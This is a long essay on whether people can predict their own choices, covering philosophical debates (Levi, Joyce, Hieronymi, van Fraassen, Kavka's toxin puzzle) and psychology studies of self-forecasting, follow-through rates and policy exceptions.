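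In *Heart of DARCness* (2019), Liu and Price reply that such gaps are familiar. Miss Marple is 75 per cent confident that the butler did it when she finds new evidence at lunch. She spends the afternoon working out what it means. Saying that she is still 75 per cent confident would be misleading, but she has no new figure yet. This makes the gaps look less strange, but it doesn't answer the petrol example. Marple can be sure all afternoon that a suspect who was abroad is innocent, just as a diner can be sure that she won't order petrol.

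The gaps also extend to other choices. Hájek imagines choosing between pizza and Chinese food tonight, believing that he will make the same choice next Tuesday. If he can't assign a probability to tonight's choice, he can't assign one to next Tuesday's either.

The repetition argument still works if a person cannot assign a probability to the choice she is making. Suppose the diner who wants a second glass of wine will refuse at 60 per cent of later dinners if she refuses tonight, and at 40 per cent if she drinks. Without a probability for tonight's choice, she can say only that her overall rate of refusal will be between 40 and 60 per cent. She can still apply the break-even condition, because it uses the difference between the two rates, which is 0.2.

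### How much of the dispute is about words

Liu and Price argue that Levi and Joyce mean different things by "prediction". Levi means a belief that rests on evidence in the ordinary way, while Joyce also includes the belief that a person forms by deciding. Levi does not deny that people form intentions, and Joyce does not claim that the professor can decide whether to accept by consulting his record. Both limit their claims to the choice a person is making now.

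Liu and Price draw on the philosopher Richard Moran to explain why they agree on this. If someone asks whether you believe it is raining, you think about the weather, not about your own mind. Similarly, if someone asks what you are going to do now, you normally think about what to do. Moran calls this the transparency of first-person thought.

In an example from Liu and Price, the owner of a bed and breakfast asks a guest whether he will have toast today and whether he expects to order it tomorrow. His answer about today is an order she can charge him for, while his answer about tomorrow is only a forecast. If she also asked whether he expected to order toast today, he would have nothing further to consider.

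This reconciles Levi and Joyce fairly well, but it does not fully answer Hájek, who thinks your past choices remain evidence about what you will do even while you are deciding. Liu and Price allow that a phone could predict the guest's order from his past purchases while he makes up his mind. They say this would not be the guest's own prediction, because the phone does not share responsibility for his decision. But if the guest read the screen and believed it, it is hard to see why the belief would not be his. It seems safer to say that he can have the prediction but can't use it as a substitute for deciding.

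### Deciding and predicting answer different questions

In *Prediction and Decision*, a draft paper for the Aristotelian Society, Pamela Hieronymi (2026) explains why a prediction can't replace a decision. A player who expects to lose a match may have predicted that she will lose, or she may have decided to throw it. In predicting, she asks whether she will lose and relies on evidence, such as her opponent's skill, while in deciding, she asks whether to lose and relies on what she thinks counts in favour of losing, such as saving her strength.

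Even if you are completely confident in a prediction of what you will choose, you still have to make the choice. Hieronymi imagines neuroscientists who put a chip in your brain and tell you that they will send you for a walk at lunchtime. Even though you believe them, you still have to decide to walk if you are to walk intentionally, and you will decide for reasons such as wanting some air.

Philosophers influenced by Kant often conclude that a person predicts from one standpoint and decides from another, and can't occupy both at once. Hieronymi disagrees. Suppose your best friend is sure that you will adopt a child, and you trust her judgement enough to be sure too. You haven't decided yet, because you don't see the reasons as clearly as she expects you to. As you come to see them, you can keep believing that she is right. The example counts against even the weak thesis, since you are certain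 what you will choose before you choose it.

Hieronymi argues that an outcome can be certain and still depend on you, which answers the objection that you can't think of the future as both open and settled. An outcome can also be uncertain without depending on you, like a 30 per cent risk that a genetic condition will become fatal whatever you do. All you can do about that risk is plan around it. The adoption is certain only because you are going to decide on it, so it would be a mistake to wait for it to happen. You could still refuse to adopt, so refusing is still an option in the usual sense, though Levi could reply that it no longer is one for you.

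If Hieronymi is right, the professor's problem is that he predicts a choice he thinks is poor, and so can't count on himself. Using a prediction in his reasoning isn't the problem, since a witness may agree to testify partly because she predicts that she will tell the truth under pressure, and nobody would object. The professor can respond sensibly by declining, much as White's caller sends her mother an email.

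Following Jean-Paul Sartre, Hieronymi says people are in bad faith only when they deceive themselves about their own part in the outcome. Someone might pretend that his forecast has already settled what he will do, although he still has to decide. Sartre's gambler, who has resolved to stop gambling, makes the opposite mistake of wanting that resolution to settle the future without further effort from him.

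### Resolving against the evidence

Berislav Marušić thinks a person can rationally resolve to do something even if the evidence suggests she will probably fail. Katia Vavova's *Deliberation and prediction* discusses his example of someone who is considering a marathon but has kept only 30 per cent of her past exercise resolutions. If she believes she will finish the training, she seems to believe against her evidence, but if she believes she will probably give up, it is hard to see how she can sincerely resolve to finish. Anyone with a poor record who wants to stop smoking faces the same difficulty.

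Marušić's solution is that she should treat her record as evidence of how difficult the training will be, not use it to predict whether she will keep this resolution. She should consider that difficulty when deciding whether and how to train.

A variant of the example makes this more attractive. Suppose she would certainly train, but can run only if she wins a place in a lottery, and her chance of winning is 30 per cent. A bookmaker would offer the same odds on her in both cases, but she can decide to keep training and can't decide to win a lottery. Vavova argues that a runner who bets against herself in the training case treats something that is up to her as though it were not, and may bring about her own failure.

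Vavova wants the runner to take the odds into account, since a smoker who ignores how hard it is to quit may try without any support. She sketches two suggestions. The runner might believe she is less likely to fail than her record indicates, or she might treat the record as weaker evidence than the lottery odds. Both suggestions face a serious difficulty. The runner's past resolutions were up to her too, and she still broke 70 per cent of them, so the fact that this one is up to her can't be enough to improve the odds. Something relevant must be different this time, such as having a training partner.

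Hieronymi thinks a person's record can serve both as evidence of difficulty and as a basis for prediction. She argues against Marušić that difficulty may not be the problem, because the original plan could be the easiest one available if the person could rely on herself to carry it out.

The follow-through threshold removes some of the pressure to choose between giving up and believing against the evidence. Suppose finishing the marathon is worth 10 to the runner, never starting is worth 0, and giving up after a few weeks is worth −2. The threshold is then 2/12, or about 0.17. Her follow-through probability of 0.3 is above the threshold, so she should start training, and she can try hard without believing that she will probably finish.

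Promises are a harder case because they invite another person to rely on them. If someone promises lifelong fidelity, her partner wants more than a sincere attempt with a 30 per cent chance of success. Marušić's view would let her make the promise without treating her record as a prediction of whether she will keep it. But if she breaks it, as her record suggested she would, her partner will suffer much of the harm.

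### An agent that defies every prediction

Some predictions fail because hearing them changes what the person does, a problem unrelated to bets or standpoints. *Does deliberation limit prediction?*, an online essay, describes a machine that predicts people's next acts with 99 per cent accuracy. One of its subjects, Bob, is a rebel. If someone tells him he is at least 50 per cent likely to do something, he doesn't do it, and if they tell him the probability is lower, he does.

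The machine can predict Bob accurately as long as he doesn't see the prediction. Suppose the researchers show him the predicted chance that he will press a button. He does whatever the screen shows is less likely, so he presses the button at 20 per cent but not at 70 per cent. At exactly 50 per cent, he doesn't press it.

Three assumptions therefore can't all be true: the machine predicts every process accurately, Bob can receive its prediction, and he always defies the prediction he receives. The essay compares this to the halting problem in computer science. No program can determine, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop, because one could write a second program that does the opposite of whatever the first predicts it will do.

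Unlike the crowding-out thesis, this limit allows most people to predict most of their choices and also applies to outside observers. Observers can get round it by hiding their prediction from Bob. If they know that the screen will show 70 per cent, they can write in a sealed envelope that he won't press the button. If Bob is his own predictor, he can't hide the final prediction from himself. The essay suggests that he may then be unable to rebel, if he can't help predicting his act correctly once he intends to do it. A related difficulty arises for programs designed to prove what they themselves will do.

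A person can sometimes predict a choice accurately even when the forecast influences it. Suppose the professor works harder when he fears he will fail, so that if he forecasts a probability x of following through, the true probability is 0.6 − 0.5x. A forecast of 0.2 would be wrong, because it would raise the true probability to 0.5. But a forecast of 0.4 would be accurate, because the true probability would also be 0.4. He can therefore predict himself accurately if he allows for how he will react to the forecast. No forecast would be accurate for Bob, because his behaviour switches completely when his forecast crosses 50 per cent.

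### Predicting tomorrow's choice

Most defenders of the crowding-out thesis apply it only to the choice a person is now making. Levi, as Rabinowicz quotes him, thinks a person can predict her choices at other times in the same way she predicts other people's. Ramsey also accepted that someone could sensibly ask, "Shall I be able to keep it up?", although he thought this meant separating oneself from one's future self. Spohn and Frederic Schick have considered extending versions of the thesis to later choices. If the thesis did extend that far, the professor could not use his record to decide whether to accept the review, which is a strong reason to reject the extension.

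The restricted thesis gives some support to sophisticated choice, because Levi argues that it prevents people from treating a whole plan as a single present option. Today the professor can choose to accept or decline, but he can't yet choose to write. He has to predict whether he will, and since the probability that he will follow through is 0.2, he should decline.

If he accepts anyway, he will eventually have to decide whether to write the review. He may still need to predict later steps, such as whether he will finish a draft he starts. But his earlier prediction that he wouldn't write is no longer a reason not to, because writing the review is now worth 10 and not writing it is worth 0.

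## How accurately people predict their own behaviour

The professor needs to know how likely he is to write the review, and the easiest way to get an estimate is to ask himself. Psychologists have tested such estimates by asking people what they will do and how confident they are, then checking later. People are overconfident if they are right less often than their stated confidence implies, and underconfident if they are right more often.

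### Decisions people are already weighing

In *The Weighing of Evidence and the Determinants of Confidence* (1992), the psychologists Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky asked colleagues who were choosing between job offers how likely they were to take one job over the other. On average, they were 66 per cent confident in the choice they predicted, but 23 of the 24 (96 per cent) took the job they had rated more likely. These predictions were about a choice, so nobody had to carry out a plan for them to come true.

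A sample of 24 is small, but even a pessimistic estimate puts the true accuracy near 79 per cent, well above 66. The colleagues' answers are harder to interpret. Someone who is negotiating may understate her preference, and naming a favourite may make her more likely to stick with it. Griffin and Tversky studied people who already had their offers, and did not test anyone's first guess, so some readers go too far in concluding that once you can guess what you will choose, you have already chosen.

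In *Decision Under Conflict*, Tversky (1992) summarises his and Griffin's explanation that people judge by the strength of the evidence, such as the warmth of a letter of recommendation, and pay too little attention to its weight, such as the credibility of the writer. They are therefore overconfident when the evidence is striking but unreliable, and underconfident when it is weak but reliable. For example, someone who finds the arguments for two good jobs almost balanced doubts which she will take. But even a slight preference predicts her choice well if it is unlikely to change.

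Griffin and Tversky also had 24 people play a game in which each player could cooperate or defect. The players were 84 per cent confident in forecasts of their own moves and right 81 per cent of the time. They were about as confident in forecasts of their partners' moves, at 83 per cent, but right only 68 per cent of the time. This game also tested predictions of a choice, and the players knew their own intentions much better than their partners'.

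People may also be closer to a decision than they realise. *People use less information than they think to make up their minds* (Klein and O'Brien, 2018) reports seven studies in which people expected to look at more evidence before deciding than they actually did. The studies covered judgments of peers, marriage prospects and political candidates, among other things. People who misjudge how soon they will decide may still correctly predict what they will decide.

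### Forecasts for the coming year

Vallone, Griffin, Lin and Ross (1990), in *Overconfident Prediction of Future Actions and Outcomes by Self and Others*, asked 92 students to predict what they and their roommates would do later in the academic year, such as whether they would go to the beach. The students were overconfident about both. They were 79 per cent confident in their predictions about themselves, but only 69 per cent of those predictions were right. For their roommates, the figures were 77 and 66 per cent. Even when students were at least 90 per cent confident about themselves, they were wrong about a quarter of the time.

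This study measures what people did over the following months, so it is closer to a test of follow-through than of a pending choice. However, going to the beach is not really a plan in the professor's sense.

The students were most overconfident when their predictions went against the base rate, which is the proportion of people in a similar position who do the thing predicted. A student who expects to do something that only one in five students does needs unusually good evidence about herself.

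The error extends beyond one group of students. According to *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making*, Lee Ross and his colleagues found roughly 10 to 15 per cent overconfidence in experiments involving more than 10,000 judgements about people's own behaviour and that of others. Griffin and Tversky, who knew of the students' results when they published the job-offer study, argued that the relation between the strength and the weight of the evidence matters more than whether the forecast is about oneself. For example, a student may have a strong wish in October to go to the beach, but that wish has little weight as evidence of what the student will do in May.

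### Why strong intentions produce poor forecasts

Psychologists Derek Koehler and Connie Poon proposed in 2006 that people base self-predictions on the strength of their present intention and adjust too little for everything else. About two weeks before a blood donation clinic, they asked students whether they would give blood. The students' forecasts rose steeply with the strength of their intentions, but actual donation rates rose much less. Only 20 per cent of the students donated.

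In another experiment, Koehler and Poon asked people to predict whether they would take part in a web survey for a student's research project. Telling them that their help was crucial strengthened their intentions and raised their forecasts, but had little effect on how many took part. A reminder just before the survey barely changed the forecasts but substantially increased participation. In later experiments by other researchers, people typically benefited from a reminder but would not pay for one.

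Both experiments measure whether people complete a plan. They suggest that a flattering letter from the editor might raise the professor's forecast more than his chance of following through, while a calendar entry might raise his chance of following through more than his forecast.

A common explanation for people's optimism about their own behaviour is that they neglect obstacles. Poon, Koehler and Buehler (2014), in *On the psychology of self-prediction*, tested this explanation in three experiments, the first with shoppers leaving a hardware store with supplies for a home or garden project. The researchers reached 130 of them again a month later. On average, these shoppers had given themselves a 92 per cent chance of finishing within 30 days, but only 75 per cent reported that they had. Of the 87 who had been certain they would finish, 85 per cent had done so.

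The second experiment used telephone surveys in Ontario, asking adults to name a household project or leisure activity that they hoped to complete within three months but had not started. The 266 who answered both surveys gave themselves a 67 per cent chance of success on average, but 31 per cent succeeded. People aged 40 and over were no more accurate than younger people, overestimating by 38 percentage points compared with 33. Both experiments relied on people's own reports of whether they had completed their plans, so the true gaps are larger if anyone exaggerated their success.

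The survey's projects may have failed more often partly because their deadline was longer. Tversky mentions research in which people with more time for a task were less likely to complete it. But the shoppers had also taken a first step by buying supplies, which could explain the difference too, and these experiments cannot separate the two explanations.

Poon and colleagues asked some people to rate possible obstacles and competing demands before making a forecast. Their forecasts were no lower than those of people who had not done the rating, which suggests that neglect of obstacles did not cause the optimism. People had apparently allowed for these difficulties already, since those who expected more of them gave lower forecasts than others with equally strong intentions. The ratings and forecasts together predicted who would finish no better than the forecasts alone.

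On average, people in the telephone survey predicted roughly how much obstacles would affect them. They rated the likely effect at 5.8 on a ten-point scale, and after three months they rated the actual effect at 6.0. But the two ratings had a correlation of only 0.23, where 1 would be a perfect correlation, so each person's prediction was a poor guide to how much obstacles would affect that person.

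Poon and colleagues conclude that people allow enough for obstacles they can name, but give too much weight to how determined they feel. In the telephone survey, people overestimated by about 3.5 percentage points more for each extra point of intention on the ten-point scale. The shoppers showed no such statistically reliable pattern, perhaps because nearly 80 per cent of them had given their intentions the highest rating.

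In the third experiment, 266 students forecast whether they would give blood. Some first considered eight things that might prevent them and eight that might help. These students agreed more readily than the others that circumstances might stop them, yet they did not lower their forecasts or base them less on their intentions. The researchers did not check who donated.

Naming obstacles sometimes helps. Poon and colleagues cite earlier research in which it made people less optimistic about how long a task would take. But a person who lists every obstacle she can think of may still be too optimistic, because the one that stops her may not be on the list.

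### Forecasting oneself and forecasting others

*The Psychologist*, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, describes a "holier-than-thou" effect, in which people predict their peers' behaviour more accurately than their own. In a well-known study of follow-through on a very small plan, Nicholas Epley and David Dunning asked students at Cornell University whether they would buy a daffodil in an upcoming charity sale. Eighty-three per cent said they would, and the students expected 56 per cent of their peers to buy one. When the sale took place, 43 per cent did.

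This seems to contradict the finding that students predicted their own behaviour slightly better than their roommates' behaviour, but predicting how many people will do something is different from predicting which ones will. People's own good intentions don't inflate their estimates of how many peers will buy a flower, whereas inside knowledge helps them predict what a particular person will do. Poon and colleagues found that self-predictions correlated with completion at 0.36 and 0.29 in their first two experiments, so the predictions were somewhat informative even though they were too high.

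People are also overconfident when they predict what someone else will do. In five studies reported in *The overconfidence effect in social prediction* (Dunning, Griffin and colleagues, 1990), people predicted how a specific peer would respond to various situations, and were more confident than their accuracy justified. An outside view helps mainly by supplying a base rate, which a person can adjust for what she knows about herself.

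A person's own past behaviour can give her a better base rate, if she uses it. In studies of how people complete their plans, Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994, *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*) found that people underestimated how long their own tasks would take, but not how long other people's would. Participants who thought aloud while predicting mostly described how the work would go, and people tended to explain past experiences in ways that made those experiences seem irrelevant. The optimism disappeared when the researchers told participants to connect relevant past experiences with their predictions.

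This instruction may have worked where a list of obstacles failed because a record of past delays includes those whose causes nobody would have thought to list. The professor can expect that he may fail to write his next review without knowing why he failed to write eight of the last ten.

### Gym contracts and unpleasant work

A person may know that she has present bias, the economists' term for giving too much weight to immediate discomfort and pleasure, but underestimate how strong it is. Suppose a visit to the gym will bring her later health benefits worth 10. She expects that when the time comes to go, she will count those benefits at 80 per cent of their value, or 8, but she will actually count them at half, or 5.

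She correctly predicts that she will go if going takes 3 units of effort and that she won't if it takes 9. But if it takes 6, she predicts that she will go and then stays at home. Because she is only partly aware of her present bias, she is right about the easiest and hardest visits and wrong about those in between.

Real gym members behave as though they make this mistake. In *Paying Not to Go to the Gym* (2006), the economists Stefano DellaVigna and Ulrike Malmendier studied the attendance of nearly 8,000 members of three American health clubs. Members who chose a monthly contract costing more than $70 went about 4.3 times a month. They paid more than $17 per visit, though a ten-visit pass cost $10 per visit.

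These records show what members did, but only indirectly what they expected to do. A member might knowingly pay too much for a monthly membership because it is easier to go when each visit is free. That doesn't easily explain why monthly members take more than two months, on average, to cancel after their last visit. DellaVigna and Malmendier think the best explanation is that people overestimate how often they will go or how promptly they will cancel.

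In *An Experiment on Time Preference and Misprediction in Unpleasant Tasks* (2019), Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin compared people's predictions of their own choices with the choices they made. Participants did tedious transcription for pay. They chose how much work to do at different wages, sometimes immediately and sometimes at a later date, and also predicted their later choices. They chose less work when they had to do it immediately, but they predicted little of this drop.

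The experiment compares predicted choices with actual ones, so it shows that people can mispredict their choices as well as the completion of their plans. The colleagues with job offers were already comparing their options, but the transcribers had to predict a choice that would feel different when the work was about to start. The diner who plans in the afternoon to refuse a second glass of wine has the same difficulty.

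### When a prediction changes the behaviour

Asking people to predict their behaviour can change it. In 1980 the psychologist Steven Sherman had callers ask people whether they would agree to spend three hours collecting money for the American Cancer Society if someone asked them. About 48 per cent predicted that they would. When a different caller later made the request, 31 per cent of those who had made a prediction agreed, compared with 4 per cent of those who had not.

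The forecasts were too optimistic, but making them apparently brought people's behaviour closer to what they had predicted. Psychologists call this the self-prophecy effect, or more broadly the question-behaviour effect. Sherman's result concerns whether people agreed to collect money, which is easier than spending three hours doing it.

Anthony Greenwald and colleagues reported a similar effect on voting in 1987. In a small sample of students, about 87 per cent of those asked to predict whether they would vote later voted, compared with about 62 per cent of those not asked. But Jennifer Smith, Alan Gerber and Anton Orlich repeated the test with a much larger sample, in a study published in 2003, and found no evidence that predicting increased turnout.

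In 2016, Chantelle Wood and colleagues combined 116 published tests of the question-behaviour effect and found a small average effect of about a quarter of a standard deviation, enough to raise a rate of 50 per cent to roughly 61 per cent. The real average may be smaller, since researchers are more likely to publish tests that find an effect. The professor might gain a little by predicting aloud that he will write the review, but he should not expect an effect nearly as large as Sherman's.

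People also respond to the idea that someone else has predicted what they will do. In *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, Naito and Shirado (2026) tested 1,305 people in four studies, mostly using a version of Newcomb's problem in which one box held $1 and the other held either $3 or nothing. Some participants were told that an AI system had predicted their choice and put $3 in the second box only if it expected them to take that box alone and leave the $1. Others were told that a random device had determined the contents. No AI had predicted anything, and in the first three studies participants chose without learning what the supposed prediction was.

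In both studies, people made their choices immediately and with real money. In the first, 41 of 100 people left the dollar when they believed an AI had predicted their choice, compared with 26 of 100 in the random condition. In the second, with 601 people, 42 to 45 per cent left it when they believed this, compared with 15 per cent in the random condition. Across the two studies, the supposed prediction multiplied the odds of leaving the dollar by 3.39.

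Naito and Shirado suggest that the prediction led people to reason evidentially, treating their own choice as a sign of what was in the box. The participants' beliefs fit this explanation only loosely. On average, they thought the AI was right about 62 per cent of the time, but evidential reasoning favours leaving the dollar only if the AI is right more than two-thirds of the time. At 62 per cent, the expected value of leaving the dollar is 0.62 × 3 = $1.86, while that of taking both boxes is 1 + 0.38 × 3 = $2.14.

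Some participants may have believed that it was. But those who left the dollar and those who took it did not differ reliably in how accurate they thought the AI was. Naito and Shirado infer that people must also differ in how closely their actions match what they expected to do, though the participants' choices do not directly show this.

The effect also occurs when the predictor is human. The third study gave 303 people imaginary decisions about a job interview, a mobile data coupon and freelance work. They chose the option equivalent to leaving the dollar in 37 per cent of cases when a human expert had predicted their choice, 27 per cent when an AI had, and 11 per cent when nobody had.

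In the fourth study, 201 people chose five times and saw the supposed prediction after each round. For about half of them, the AI always predicted that they would take both boxes, so the second box was always empty. Fewer people left the dollar as the rounds went on, but 31 per cent still left it in the last round. Naito and Shirado compare this with the 15 per cent in the second study's random condition, but those people chose only once, so the comparison is weak.

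Across both groups in the fourth study, the AI's accuracy rose from 51 to 59 per cent because people changed their behaviour, while its predictions stayed the same. Predictions can therefore be accurate partly because people adapted to them. Someone who reads his own pessimistic forecasts could make them accurate in the same way, by behaving as they predict.

### From a stated forecast to a probability

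A person should give the most weight to a forecast of her own behaviour when she is already comparing the options, expects to choose soon, and will face no new temptation before then. If she is choosing between jobs and leans towards one, she can be more confident than she feels that she will take it. For plans that take weeks, she should usually lower her forecast, and be especially careful when her main evidence is that she feels determined.

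Poon and colleagues fitted regressions to the data from their first two experiments. The table gives the completion rates these regressions imply for people who stated a given forecast, which indicate how large the correction can be.

| Stated chance of finishing | Shoppers with supplies, 30 days | Projects not yet started, three months |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 31% | 18% |
| 70% | 54% | 29% |
| 90% | 75% | 43% |
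| 100% | 83% | 50% |

The lower rows are more reliable for the shoppers, because two-thirds of the shoppers had said 100 per cent. Even people who were certain they would finish a project they had not started finished it only about half the time. If the professor is like them, his chance of following through would be below the 0.6 he needs to justify accepting the review, however confident he was. But he may differ from them, because an editor is waiting for his review and nobody was waiting for most of their projects.

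The professor can do better by recording his forecasts as well as his reviews. According to *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making*, expert bridge players, professional oddsmakers and weather forecasters, who regularly learn how their judgements turned out, may show little or no overconfidence. Suppose the professor accepted 10 reviews and felt sure of finishing 8 of them, but wrote only 2, both among those 8. He was then right in 2 of the 8 cases where he felt sure, so feeling sure again should raise his estimate of the chance that he will finish a review from 0.2 to only 0.25.

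## When a track record should outweigh present reasoning

The professor's record of finished reviews helps him predict whether he will finish the next one. A record can also help a person judge whether her reasoning is sound. She may need that help when she can already tell what she will conclude and wonders whether to act on it without further thought, or when she finds a convincing reason to break one of her policies today.

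### Acting on a conclusion one can already predict

Suppose the professor has a job offer from another university. He plans to think about it for another week, but he is nearly sure he will take it. In Griffin and Tversky's study, the colleagues with job offers nearly always took the job they expected to take, so his forecast is probably right. He might conclude that he should accept now and skip the week of deliberation.

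That doesn't follow unless he also has some reason to think that the conclusion he will reach is a good one.

In *Belief and the Problem of Ulysses and the Sirens*, the philosopher Bas van Fraassen (1995) asks how people's present opinions should relate to those they expect to hold later. In his example, a weather forecaster gives a forecast at 6 pm and updates it at 8 am, using data that arrive overnight. One evening he puts the chance of rain at 50 per cent. Someone who studies his methods finds that, whatever data arrive, he will give a figure below 20 per cent in the morning. His evening forecast is faulty because he could already have lowered it.

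Van Fraassen's reflection principle generalises this. A person's present opinion must lie within the range of opinions that she thinks she may hold at a given later time. For people whose opinions are precise probabilities, he derives a stricter version:

P(A | p_t(A) = x) = x

Here P is her present probability and p_t is her probability at the later time t. On the supposition that she will be 80 per cent confident of A tomorrow, she should be 80 per cent confident of it now. Her present probability should also equal the average of the probabilities she may have tomorrow, weighted by how likely she is to have each.

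Suppose the professor thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that after another week of thought he will be 90 per cent confident that the new job is better, and a 30 per cent chance that he will be 40 per cent confident. He should now be 75 per cent confident (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.75).

He can use the same figures to decide whether to keep thinking. Let the better job be worth 10 and the worse one 0. Accepting today has an expected value of 7.5. If he waits, he will accept in the first case, for an expected value of 9, and decline in the second, for an expected value of 6. Waiting is therefore worth 0.7 × 9 + 0.3 × 6 = 8.1, which is 0.6 more than accepting today. He should spend the week thinking if the downsides of doing so add up to less than 0.6.

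Suppose the less favourable result would still leave him 60 per cent confident in the new job. He would accept either way, so waiting the week can't improve his choice and he should accept today. A predicted conclusion is a reason to stop deliberating only if the person trusts the reasoning that would lead to it and expects to learn nothing that would change the choice.

Van Fraassen had earlier defended the principle with an argument about betting. In his example, a boy named Pierino thinks one block is worth three marbles but knows that in a year he will think one marble is worth three blocks. He would sell three marbles for one block now and buy them back for nine blocks in a year. He would then have the same marbles and eight fewer blocks, a loss he could have foreseen. Van Fraassen no longer relies on such arguments, because they assume a theory of decision that may be oversimplified.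 He appeals instead to the forecaster's integrity, since nobody who takes forecasting seriously could be content with an evening forecast that he knows his own methods will overturn.

### When the later self will be impaired

Ulysses believes that steering his ship towards the rocks would be disastrous. He also believes that when he hears the Sirens sing, he will think the rocks lead to peace and happiness. If he followed the reflection principle, it seems he would have to think that now.

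Van Fraassen's more ordinary example is a diner who, after an aperitif, a bottle or two of wine and some brandy, feels confident that he can drive home. Suppose that before dinner he thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that he will be fit to drive afterwards. He would feel fit on 95 per cent of the evenings when he was, but also on 90 per cent of the evenings when he wasn't. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that he is fit, given that he feels fit, is

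(0.05 × 0.95) / (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.95 × 0.90) ≈ 0.053.

His later confidence is almost no evidence that he is fit, because he would feel it either way. A sober friend's judgement would be better evidence. If the friend would call him fit on 95 per cent of the evenings when he was and on only 5 per cent of the others, hearing the friend call him fit would raise the probability that he is to 0.5.

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed limiting the principle to changes of mind that the person herself considers reasonable. Van Fraassen prefers not to limit it and argues that the supposed counterexamples fail. In some of them, he says, the person's later state is so disordered that she no longer has opinions of her own, and what she says in her sleep or under hypnosis doesn't count as her opinion. In other cases, he thinks, a person should refuse to predict that she will change her mind irrationally.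 He imagines a scientist who learns that a dietary deficiency causes belief in materialism, and that her own diet will have this deficiency for five years. He thinks she should say that, now that she knows, she will take care to change her mind only for good reasons.

People can sometimes make such corrections. Van Fraassen mentions people who predict rain when their chilblains hurt. If the chilblains get worse, they start waiting for more pain before predicting rain. But a promise to be careful offers little protection to someone who has often made it before. Like Marušić's runner, the scientist needs to point to something that will be different this time.

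Green and Hitchcock (1994), in *Reflections on reflection*, argue that a proper interpretation of the principle leaves the status of the counterexamples open. Someone deciding whether to defer to her later self can leave that question open too. She can limit the principle, as Jeffrey does, or deny that some later states contain real opinions, but either way she has to judge today whether her later opinion will respond to the facts.

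A later self can also be sober but know less. William Talbot's example is a man who is sure he ate a croissant this morning but expects that in a year, having forgotten, he will think it unlikely. Van Fraassen replies that in a year the man should have an opinion only about how often he ate croissants, and none about this morning. Either way, he has no reason now to doubt that he ate the croissant. A predicted opinion deserves deference if the later self will keep the relevant evidence the person has now, perhaps add to it, and reason about it at least as well.

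### Making an exception to a policy

Policies cause the opposite problem. A climber has decided to turn back at two o'clock, wherever she is, so that she gets down before dark. At two o'clock today she is close to the summit, the weather is good, and she reasons that she has time to go on. Should she trust this reasoning?

Let r be the probability that her reasoning is right, g what she gains by making an exception if it is, and l what she loses if it isn't. She should deviate from the policy only if

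r × g > (1 − r) × l,

which is the same as r > l / (g + l). This is the follow-through threshold in another form, with turning back as the option of not starting.

Suppose reaching the summit and getting down safely would be worth 2 units more to her than turning back, and getting caught in the dark would be 10 units worse. The threshold is then 10/12, or about 0.83. She feels 90 per cent sure she has time. If she uses that figure, going on has an expected gain of 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 and an expected loss of 0.1 × 10 = 1, so she should go on.

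But suppose her diary records ten earlier climbs on which she felt equally sure at two o'clock, and continuing was safe on only seven of them. With r at 0.7, the expected gain falls to 1.4 and the expected loss rises to 3, so she should turn back.

The threshold doesn't depend on how often she will face this choice. If she faces n identical choices and reasons the same way each time, both sides of the inequality are multiplied by n, which cancels out. The repetition argument can change the result only if today's exception goes with further exceptions later, whose losses she would then have to add. When a decision recurs, she gains a success rate that she can compare with how confident she feels.

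Ten climbs is a small sample. If her reasoning were right five times in six, which is the threshold, she would still be right on seven or fewer of ten climbs about 22 per cent of the time. So she might want to give her present confidence some weight. Suppose she counts it as ten more climbs, nine of them successful. Her combined rate is then 16 out of 20, or 0.8, which is still too low. To break even, she would have to count it as twenty climbs with eighteen successes, for a total of 25 out of 30. If her record were 70 successes in 100, her confidence would have to count as far more climbs.

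Philosophers call information about the quality of one's own reasoning higher-order evidence. One approach to it, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Self-Doubt*, is to treat oneself as a measuring instrument and match one's confidence to one's expected reliability. *Respecting All The Evidence* defends a principle of this kind, which it calls Evidential Calibration, against philosophers who think that only higher-order evidence matters or that only first-order evidence, which bears directly on the question, does. The climber's view of the sky and her diary are both evidence about whether to go on, and she has to decide how much the view should count given the diary's record of her past readings of the sky.

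### Temptation can change what people judge best

A strong wish for the summit can make the climber's confidence even less reliable. In *Willing, Wanting, Waiting* (2009), the philosopher Richard Holton argues that temptation often changes what a person judges best as well as what they want, which he calls judgement shift. While the temptation lasts, the diner who wants a second glass of wine thinks it is worth more than an evening's work.

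Holton's evidence includes experiments by the psychologists Rachel Karniol and Dale Miller, in which children could have a small reward at once or wait for one they preferred. Some of the children came to think less of the preferred reward while they waited. This fits Holton's view, but it doesn't establish how often the same thing happens to adults. Some children might also have decided to give up first, then lowered their opinion of the preferred reward as an excuse.

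If Holton is right, a person who gives in may be following her judgement at the time, so weakness of will can't simply be acting against one's better judgement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* describes his alternative, on which the weak-willed person is irresolute. On Holton's account, she revises a resolution too readily, and strength of will often means not reopening the question. The deviation rule helps explain why this can be rational, since the diner who reconsiders at the table has to rely on judgement the wine has already affected.

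Judgement shift also affects how she should keep her record. Suppose she is right about nine in ten of the exceptions she considers in the afternoon but only four in ten of those she considers at dinner. If half her decisions were of each kind, her overall rate would be 65 per cent, and relying on it would make her trust her judgement too much at dinner and too little in the afternoon. She could also write down how much the second glass seems worth in the afternoon, at dinner and the next morning. If the afternoon and morning figures agree and the dinner figure is much higher, she has good evidence that her judgement shifts.

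### The toxin puzzle

The climber keeps to her deadline because her argument against it may be wrong. The case is harder when the argument for abandoning a plan is plainly right. In *The Toxin Puzzle*, the philosopher Gregory Kavka (1983) imagines a billionaire who offers you a toxin that would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He will pay you a million dollars tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink it tomorrow afternoon. A reliable brain scanner will detect whether you have that intention. Once you have been paid, you are free to change your mind and keep the money without drinking the toxin.

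You would happily endure a day's illness for a million dollars. But by tomorrow afternoon the money will either be in your account or not, and drinking won't change that. You will then have a good reason not to drink and no reason to drink. Since you can foresee this tonight, it is hard to see how you can sincerely intend to drink. Planning to form the intention and then change your mind won't help, because anyone with that plan doesn't intend to drink.

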